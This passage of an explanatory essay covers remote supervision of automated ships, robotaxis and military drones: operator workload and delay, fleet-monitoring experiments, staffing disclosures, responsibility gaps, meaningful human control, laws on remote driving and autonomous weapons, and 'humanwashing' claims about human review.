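Suppose a shore operator can take over in one minute, but first has to spend 19 minutes guiding another ship through traffic. The automation then has to predict 20 minutes ahead, as far as it would if it had to wake a sleeping officer on board. Sharing an operator between ships can therefore eliminate the faster response that made shore control attractive.

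Several ships may also need help at once, because fog or a failed satellite link can affect every ship in an area. An operator who takes direct control of one ship has little attention left for the others, so a shore centre needs someone else to take over the rest of the fleet. Few ships work this way yet, and these claims are more predictions from response times than findings from practice.

### Watching a fleet for trouble

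Operators could also watch all the cars and decide for themselves which ones need help. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) had 24 people watch simulated fleets of three, five, seven and nine cars for 15 minutes each. Videos from all the cars appeared on one large screen. When participants thought a car was stuck, they assigned it to an imaginary second operator instead of solving the problem themselves.

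Each video had a coloured border, a text message from the car and a timer showing how long the car had been stationary. The border turned amber when the car had been stationary for ten seconds but predicted that it would move again. In each trial, the experimenters left out this alert during one car's final stop. They expected people to miss more cars that needed help.

Instead, participants intervened more often without the alert, whether or not the car needed help. Bogg and Birrell suggest that the amber border reassured people by making the car seem aware of its situation, and that people felt a stronger urge to act without it. The alert therefore reduced both unnecessary interventions and some that might have been useful.

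The missing alert always came in a car's last event, so tiredness or expectations about the end of a trial could have contributed to the effect. The results concern the display, not the maximum fleet size, which Bogg and Birrell examined in a separate paper. But they show that a large fleet can also create work through unnecessary interventions, each of which takes up a second operator's time. Participants were more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still. More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, but participants could not see them doing so.

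The car's messages influenced participants most. When a car requested help, they gave it 92% of the time, and when it did not, they left it alone 94% of the time. Bogg and Birrell recommend a message confirming that a car is working as expected, and no message when the car is uncertain. That seems risky, because silence could also mean that the link or display has failed. A message that the car is uncertain would be clearer, and the participants' response to direct requests suggests it would work.

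### Staffing and control in 2026

Waymo's figures imply one agent for about every 43 cars, but some of those cars would have been parked or charging. The fleet was driving more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles of driving per hour for each agent on duty. If the cars averaged 15 mph, roughly 1,600 would have been moving at a time, or 23 per agent. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by late November, so the February ratio may be out of date.

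According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars but have since relaxed the rule. We can't infer much about safety from the difference between three cars per operator and 43 without knowing how often the cars need help and whether the operator has to watch them.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and said that the rate of requests per mile had fallen. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles now accounted for about 6% of its remote interactions, down from about 90% in 2022. This is encouraging for that kind of problem, but a smaller share does not show that the total number of requests fell.

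The companies were more open about what their staff can do and how long messages take.

| Company | Remote staff | Can they move the vehicle directly? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | US | No | 100–140 ms |
| Motional | US | No | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | US | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | US | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not disclosed |
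| Waymo | US and Philippines | Only to prompt a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph; unused outside training by February 2026 | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) |
| Zoox | US | No | 333 ms at worst |

Working hours also differ widely. May Mobility's staff work shifts of less than eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks. Neither company gave evidence that its schedule keeps people alert.

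### Do robotaxis need constant watching?

The companies argue that they do not, because the software does all the driving and the staff only give advice. This argument is convincing for collision avoidance. The link delays even a remote driver with a single car, and someone watching 20 cars would usually be slower still, so a car that relied on that person to brake for a child would be very dangerous.

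According to Waymo's figures, reported in *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026), its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. This is good evidence that driverless cars with remote staff can operate safely without constant watching. It does not show how much the remote staff contribute, since the cars had their help throughout.

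The companies' claim that the software will reject dangerous advice is weaker. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The software can easily reject a path that leads into a wall, but when it needs a person to interpret something it cannot, it may have no good way to detect a wrong answer.

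Answering requests also doesn't help with problems that the software misses. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from driverless operation on freeways, and the company paused its freeway rides everywhere. If the software didn't flag these problems, a remote operator could have caught them only by watching the right car at the time. A program that checks every car's route against known closures would probably be a better safeguard than a person watching dozens of screens.

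In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2025) expects people to remain involved in running robotaxis for at least this decade and probably the next. Koopman sees the challenge as reducing their involvement while keeping the cars acceptably safe. The evidence fits this view better than the idea that robotaxis are really remote-controlled cars or that their remote staff hardly matter.

### Cummings's lessons from drones

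Missy Cummings, one of Mitchell's co-authors, is a former US Navy fighter pilot who studied drone crews and now teaches robotics at George Mason University. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) summarises five lessons she draws for robotaxi companies, on delay, controls, workload, training and emergency planning.

Cummings gives an example of delay in which a Waymo operator told a car to turn left when the traffic light looked yellow on the screen but had already turned red. Cummings suggests moving Waymo's operators closer than the Philippines, but by Waymo's figures this would save only about 0.2 seconds per round-trip message. An operator who takes several seconds to answer could make the same mistake even when near the car. Having the car check the light again before it moves would be more effective.

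Confusing controls caused many drone crashes. In one case, operators shut down an engine when they meant to launch a missile, much like the fuel-lever mistake at Nogales. In the Physics Today interview *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (2026), Cummings recalls aircraft accidents in which "You're not sure who's in control". Some companies now use video-game controllers to drive shuttle buses, and Cummings considers mode confusion a factor in a recent crash in Orlando. Clear controls matter most for companies whose staff can take direct control, such as Tesla. Tesla's low speed limit makes mistakes less dangerous but does not make the controls clearer.

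Staff can be bored for hours and then overwhelmed. Answering requests in turn may reduce the boredom, but the blackout shows that it does not prevent overload. A company that hires just enough people for an ordinary busy evening will have little spare capacity when something unusual affects a whole city.

The US military changed its training once it understood what skills remote pilots needed. For robotaxi operators, Zoox cites California's training requirements, and Goodall describes a 2019 Florida law requiring remote operators to hold a US driving licence. Axios therefore goes too far in reporting that no regulations govern robotaxi operators' qualifications, but there is no federal standard for remote assistance. A driving licence also does not show that someone can make sense of an unfamiliar junction in a few seconds.

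A drone that loses contact may fly to a safe area or land. Robotaxis have similar fallbacks, but a car has fewer harmless places to go, particularly in a city full of stopped traffic. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said that, after a poor response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. This seems reasonable, because an earthquake could block roads and damage the mobile network as well as cut the power, so the cars would need more help when their operators were harder to reach.

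## Danger, conscience and responsibility at a distance

Remote operators do not share the danger their machines face. Critics worry that operators will therefore take more risks than people on board would, or feel less for those they harm. Both worries are about physical distance, and most of the evidence comes from military drones. A separate worry is that nobody will be properly responsible when a remote or automated machine does harm. Whether anyone is responsible depends more on what the operator could have done to prevent the harm than on where the operator was.

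### Taking risks with other people

Some risk-taking from a distance is sensible. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) gives flying through heavily defended airspace as an example of a mission where it is better not to endanger a crew. The worrying risk is to other people, such as civilians near a target or pedestrians near a car.

Operators' fear for their own lives does not always protect the people they might fire on. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed that a missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide. A drone crew can usually wait. *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Jevglevskaja and Galliott, 2019), a review of first-hand accounts by American and British crews, retells a case from the researcher Peter Lee. As friendly troops approached a compound that Taliban fighters were using, an armed man came out.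 The drone's pilot had permission to strike but refused, thinking the man was probably a farmer. The controller on the ground scolded the pilot for endangering the troops. The pilot's own safety probably made it easier to hold fire, but the troops would have suffered if the pilot had been wrong.

Joseph Campo, a US Air Force colonel, studied 111 Predator and Reaper crew members from 13 squadrons. In 22 cases, crews reported that they had been told to strike, felt that something was wrong, and recommended a different course, which probably prevented unintended casualties. These cases show that distant crews can be careful, but they come from the crews' own accounts and do not show how often crews are careful or how many had doubts and fired anyway.

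Remote drivers tend to go more slowly on the road than drivers on board. This doesn't suggest recklessness, but they may be slowing down because of the delay and poor view rather than concern for pedestrians. To isolate the effect of danger, an experimenter could put some drivers inside the car with the windows covered and give them the same screens and delay as the remote drivers. The drivers on board would still feel the car move, so the comparison would not isolate danger completely.

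### Watching closely from far away

The best-known argument that distance dulls conscience comes from *On Killing*, by the former US Army officer David Grossman. Grossman argued that killing becomes easier as the victim gets further away. At ranges where the killer needed binoculars, radar or a camera to see the victim, he found nobody who had refused to kill and no cases of psychiatric trauma.

Grossman did this research before armed drones existed. A drone crew is thousands of miles away but can zoom in until a person fills the screen, and may watch that person for weeks. One operator described watching the same house for at least 11 hours a day for a month. Another, Brandon Bryant, found it especially hard to direct a shot at men after seeing them with their families. A bomber pilot a few miles above a target is much closer to it but usually sees far less of the people there. If distance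 affects conscience, it probably does so mainly through what the operator can perceive, which physical distance is again a poor way to measure.

Seeing more affects people differently. One Reaper pilot, Colonel Scott Brenton, reported no emotional attachment to the enemy, yet felt the hair rise on the back of his neck before firing, as it had in an F-16. Another operator joked that a driver who died in a strike on his truck was a "bonus". Some people felt elated after a strike and sad the next day.

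All of Campo's participants denied that their work was like a video game. Their denial is weaker evidence than it seems, because a fellow officer ran the study and few people would want to admit to treating killing as a game. The operator who watched the house accepted the comparison, but said the job was like playing the same level every day for four years.

Jevglevskaja and Galliott conclude that these accounts are too few and too varied to support a general claim about how crews feel. This seems right, especially since people who write memoirs or speak to journalists may be atypical of crews. But the accounts do refute the claim that distance makes every operator indifferent.

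### How common distress is

Medical records and surveys give a better idea of how common distress is. *Mental Health Diagnoses and Counseling Among Pilots of Remotely Piloted Aircraft in the United States Air Force* (Otto and Webber, 2013) compared the records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. The records ran from October 2003 to December 2011.

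The drone pilots had 25.0 new mental-health diagnoses or cases of counselling per 1,000 pilots per year, and the other pilots had 15.9, so the drone pilots' rate was about 1.6 times as high. After adjustment for age, time in service, number of deployments and earlier mental-health problems, the ratio fell to 1.1 (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 1.5). The study therefore found no clear difference between the groups, but it cannot rule out a rate 50% higher among drone pilots.

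Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 operators for *An Analysis of Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms in United States Air Force Drone Operators*. About 4.3%, or 47 people, reported symptoms that fitted post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The researchers compared this with rates of 10% to 18% among military personnel returning from deployment, and with less than 1% in drone operators' medical records. The comparison with returning personnel is loose because those rates come from other studies of people in different jobs.

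The gap between the survey and the medical records suggests that the records miss many cases, perhaps because aircrew fear losing permission to fly if they seek help. Otto and Webber's comparison would therefore be misleading if drone pilots were more or less willing to seek help than other pilots. It also left out sensor operators, who control the camera and guide the missiles.

Neither study can separate the effect of watching people die from the effects of night shifts, long hours or going home to a family after each shift. The studies also don't measure conscience. Someone can care deeply about the people on the screen without developing a disorder, or may be in great distress and still make careless decisions.

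### What responsibility requires

A remote driver with a steering wheel controls every movement of the car and can be responsible for a crash in much the same way as a driver on board. Someone in the driver's seat of an automated car may have had no real chance to prevent one. This suggests that functional distance is the greater threat to responsibility. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is unfair to hold people responsible for an outcome that they could not have foreseen or changed.
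2. To change it, they need enough information to see that something is wrong, enough time to act, and the power to make the machine do something else.
3. Automation can leave an operator without one or more of these.
4. An operator's presence, or formal authority to intervene, is therefore not enough to make the operator responsible.

Suppose an officer has to approve or refuse 60 targets an hour, and a proper check takes ten minutes. The officer can properly check at most six of them. The officer can still refuse any of the other 54, but doesn't have time to find out whether to do so.

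Physical distance can also remove these conditions. A remote driver loses information when the picture freezes, time to react when the link is slow, and the power to act when it breaks. But these failures can excuse the driver only while they last, and only if the driver could not have anticipated them and slowed down.

One difficulty with the argument is that people can put themselves in a position where they cannot act. The safety driver in the Uber crash had about a second left to act only because she had been looking down. She could have chosen to watch the road, so it seems fair to hold her partly responsible. The three conditions must therefore apply to earlier choices as well as the last moment.

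This also applies to organisations. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that armed forces that deliberately shorten the time for verifying targets cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. In the example of the 60 targets, whoever set the pace would bear much of the responsibility.

A harder problem is that nobody may meet all three conditions. The operator may have had too little time, while the designers could not have foreseen that particular accident. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The theory of meaningful human control tries to prevent such gaps without requiring anyone to have their hands on the controls. As Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, explains, it sets two conditions:

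- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour follows human reasons and intentions.
- **Tracing:** at least one person can exert control over the system and bears moral responsibility for what it does.

A self-driving car that slows down near a school can meet the tracking condition even with nobody steering, because it responds to a reason that people care about. The tracing condition requires a particular person, such as the engineer who approved the software, to be in a position to answer for what the car does. This is useful for including designers and managers in the account of responsibility, but as Calvert acknowledges, the theory still gives engineers too little explicit guidance.

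Compensation is simpler than blame, because a law can require a company to pay for the harm its machines cause even if nobody was at fault. That would help victims without settling whether the operator did wrong.

### When advice determines safety

Robotaxi companies distinguish sharply between remote driving and remote assistance. According to Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, they hold that a remote person without a steering wheel is only giving advice, and that the computer is responsible for safety because it is driving.

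Koopman objects that what matters is whether the person's decision can hurt someone. Assistants may have to decide whether a shape in the road is a person, what a police officer's gesture means, or whether a car can safely move after a crash. In January 2024, a Waymo car entered a junction on a red light after a remote operator gave it the wrong command. A moped rider with a green light fell, apparently while reacting to the car, but no injuries were reported.

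The car's ability to reject bad advice, which the companies stress, gives little protection when the car requested help because its software could not identify the colour of the traffic light.

However, Koopman's point does not make an assistant a driver. A police officer who waves a car into the path of a lorry can also cause a crash without driving the car. Influencing safety is separate from controlling the vehicle, and a law can attach duties to either.

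Koopman considers two ways of assigning responsibility. One is to hold the manufacturer responsible for negligent driving whenever the computer is in charge, even when the computer accepts bad advice. The other is to hold the assistant responsible. Koopman warns that blaming the assistant could create a "moral crumple zone", in which a person's main purpose is to take the blame for a machine's failure. An assistant may have only seconds to make sense of the scene while a supervisor times the call.

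The first option seems better. The manufacturer decides which questions the car sends, what the assistant sees and how long each answer may take, so it has more power to prevent mistakes. Koopman still wants assistants to be legally accountable if they are reckless, and wants them to have driving licences and training, with a record of who handled each call. This is compatible with holding the manufacturer mainly responsible.

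### What current law requires

Germany's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Verkehr, 2025), a transport ministry regulation in force from December 2025 to November 2030, makes a remote person the legal driver while they are steering the vehicle or are required to steer it. The second condition prevents remote drivers from escaping responsibility by neglecting the controls.

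The remote driver must be at least 21, have held a suitable licence for three years, and work for the vehicle's keeper. The driver and the control station must be in Germany, and nobody may drive two vehicles at once. Training has to cover the causes and effects of delay, motion sickness from screens, and how to hand over control.

The regulation also turns delay into a speed limit. If the total delay *τ* rises above 0.2 seconds, a car that was travelling at speed *v* must slow to

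*v* × 0.2 / *τ*.

At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres during a 0.2-second delay. If the delay rises to 0.25 seconds, the driver has to slow to 40 km/h to keep that distance the same. Slowing down compensates for late braking, but it may help less with steering, because delay can make a driver overcorrect even at lower speeds.

These rules do not cover self-driving cars. A separate German law requires such cars to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can approve manoeuvres and deactivate the car.

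*Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules, defines remote drivers and remote assistants much as the SAE standard does. Under these definitions, Tesla's staff would seem to become remote drivers whenever they steer a stuck car, even at walking pace.

California's April 2026 rules include licensing and training requirements for both remote drivers and assistants, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. For driverless operation, a manufacturer must also describe what assistants can see, how it trains them, and the average and maximum delay.

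If a car breaks a traffic law in autonomous mode, the police can issue a notice to the manufacturer. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the company must send the notice to the department within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer thought the car might injure someone. A car that follows bad advice is still in autonomous mode, so the notice would go to the manufacturer, as Koopman prefers.

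Other states' laws can be less clear. Koopman says that Oklahoma treats the computer as responsible for breaking road rules, and argues that nobody would then be responsible if an assistant in another country caused a death. This may go too far, since the victim's family could presumably still sue the company, but holding a computer responsible leaves it unclear who should be held to account.

In Britain, many of the rules do not exist yet. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat of an authorised self-driving car will generally not be criminally liable for how the car drives itself, and a licensed company will oversee cars with no one in that seat. But almost all of the Act depends on secondary legislation (Wright, Argo and Machin, 2026, *UK government's call for evidence on automated vehicle regulation*). In a consultation that closed in March 2026, the government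 asked what responsibilities and training remote operators should have (Shoosmiths, *Steering the future*).

Britain has a permit scheme for driverless taxis, but Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reported in September that London's first service had not used it. The service's cars operate under ordinary private-hire licences, which require a human driver.

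The Law Commission's *Advice to Government on Remote Driving* (2023) recommended that remote drivers should not be liable for problems beyond their control, such as a failed connection. This follows the argument that responsibility requires power. The Commission's *Analysis of the Issues Paper* (2023) records that its consultation also considered making it an offence to drive beyond line of sight without an operator's licence, and banning remote driving from abroad.

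### Who controls an autonomous weapon

Armed forces often speak of "positive" human control, which usually means that a weapon cannot fire until a person deliberately allows it. Meaningful human control also requires that the person understand what they are allowing. The crew that fired on the Tornado had only positive control of the launch.

Many people want an operator to keep control of a weapon while it is in use. Jurist's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) cites Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, researchers at the UK Ministry of Defence's laboratory, who call for weapons that require human input at specific steps in choosing and attacking a target.

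Deveraux argues that this focuses too much on the last moments of an attack. People design the weapon, give it a mission, and decide when and where to use it, so in Deveraux's view they are always in control. The monograph recommends four safeguards: training for those who plan or use such weapons, a proper decision by a commander before launch, limits on targets and situations, and an investigation after any unintended attack.

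Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* also describes human judgement as spread across design, command and operation. It suggests that operators may have the least control, because they can be tired, overloaded or too slow for the machine. They can still guide the weapon, observe it and end an attack. The evidence on supervisory control supports the view that an operator can do only a limited amount at the last moment.

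Sari (2026), a professor of international law, argues that the legal duty to verify a target concerns the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it when they activate the weapon. Suppose a commander launches a drone at 9.00 to hunt for mobile radars, and it selects a vehicle at 9.40. At launch, the commander could check that radars were lawful targets and that the area had few civilians, but not that this vehicle was a radar. A human or machine has to make that check later. Sari examines how they might divide the work, so the argument does not by itself require an operator to approve every shot.

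The value of judgement before launch depends on how well the commander can predict what the weapon will meet. The Phalanx gun, which defends against airborne threats, might run for a few minutes over an empty sea. A drone that searches a town for hours may meet people and vehicles that were not there when it took off, so the case for an operator who can still intervene is much stronger for the drone.

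Amoroso and Tamburrini, whose work Calvert reviews, propose "if-then" rules that match the kind of control to the mission, the location and how the weapon works. Under "boxed" autonomy, a person sets limits on the weapon beforehand. Under "supervised" autonomy, people watch throughout and intervene when necessary. Under "denied" autonomy, a person handles every critical event. These rules are more useful than one rule for every weapon, although supervised autonomy depends on people staying alert.

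Spreading judgement among many people could also let each of them blame the others. GIGA, a German research institute, has published a paper arguing that this creates an "accountability void", because no single person understands or controls the weapon well enough to be legally culpable. Giving each person a separate duty would partly solve this. Developers could answer for inadequate tests, commanders for choosing the wrong place or time, and operators for failing to stop an attack they could see was going wrong. These duties would not cover every accident, so the state that uses the weapon should also bear responsibility for the result.

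Governments have not settled how much human control over weapons to require. According to The Cove, an Australian Army site, US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while British policy refers to both "appropriate human oversight" and meaningful human control. These phrases leave much room for interpretation. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that several states at UN talks in March 2026 wanted binding language on human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life.

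In November, a conference in Geneva failed to start negotiations on a treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but the instrument's content and legal status remain open, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

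### Human control in name only

A claim of human control can be worse than no claim if it persuades people that a system is safer than it is. In *Humanwashing* (May 2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues compare this with "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate their care for the environment. They discuss AI systems that help make decisions in areas such as health care and finance, where suppliers often offer a "human in the loop" as reassurance without explaining what the person does.

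Wilson and colleagues object to the word "loop". A person "in the loop" at an office may only receive information. They argue that most decision systems lack the return path of a real control loop, such as the one in Sheridan's supervisory control, so "in the loop" suggests control that may not exist.

EU data-protection law can encourage organizations to add a person who approves whatever the computer recommends, because some of the rights it grants apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Adding that person might therefore leave the people affected with less protection, although regulators can insist that the human input be meaningful.

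Even a conscientious reviewer may not improve decisions. Wilson and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to reduce performance when the AI was better than the people and to improve it when the AI was not.

Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a computer gets a fraction *e* of yes-or-no decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a fraction *d* of the errors, but also overturns a fraction *f* of the correct decisions. The reviewer reduces the number of errors only if

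*ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*.

If the reviewer corrects half of the errors and overturns 2% of the correct decisions, the result depends heavily on the computer:

| Computer's errors per 100 decisions | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1.6 | 11.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The same reviewer nearly halves the poor system's errors but increases the good system's errors by half. A good system may still need a reviewer, because the errors the reviewer catches may be much more serious than the ones the reviewer adds. A reviewer may also give people someone to appeal to.

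Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the human has and whether any work demonstrates it. If no effect is evident, they consider the claim of human control likely to be humanwashing. That conclusion is a little hasty, because the supplier may not have measured the effect. But a supplier who advertises human control as a safeguard ought to measure it, for example by inserting known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches under normal time pressure.

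The same test would suit weapons. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic declined to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, worries that this seems to treat having a human authorise an attack as the central safeguard. An exercise that mixed friendly aircraft among the targets would show how often that human refused to authorise an attack.

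Robotaxi companies have the opposite incentive, to play down what their remote staff do. The test would help there too. A company could give assistants recorded scenes with known answers, then check in simulation how often the car acted on their wrong answers.
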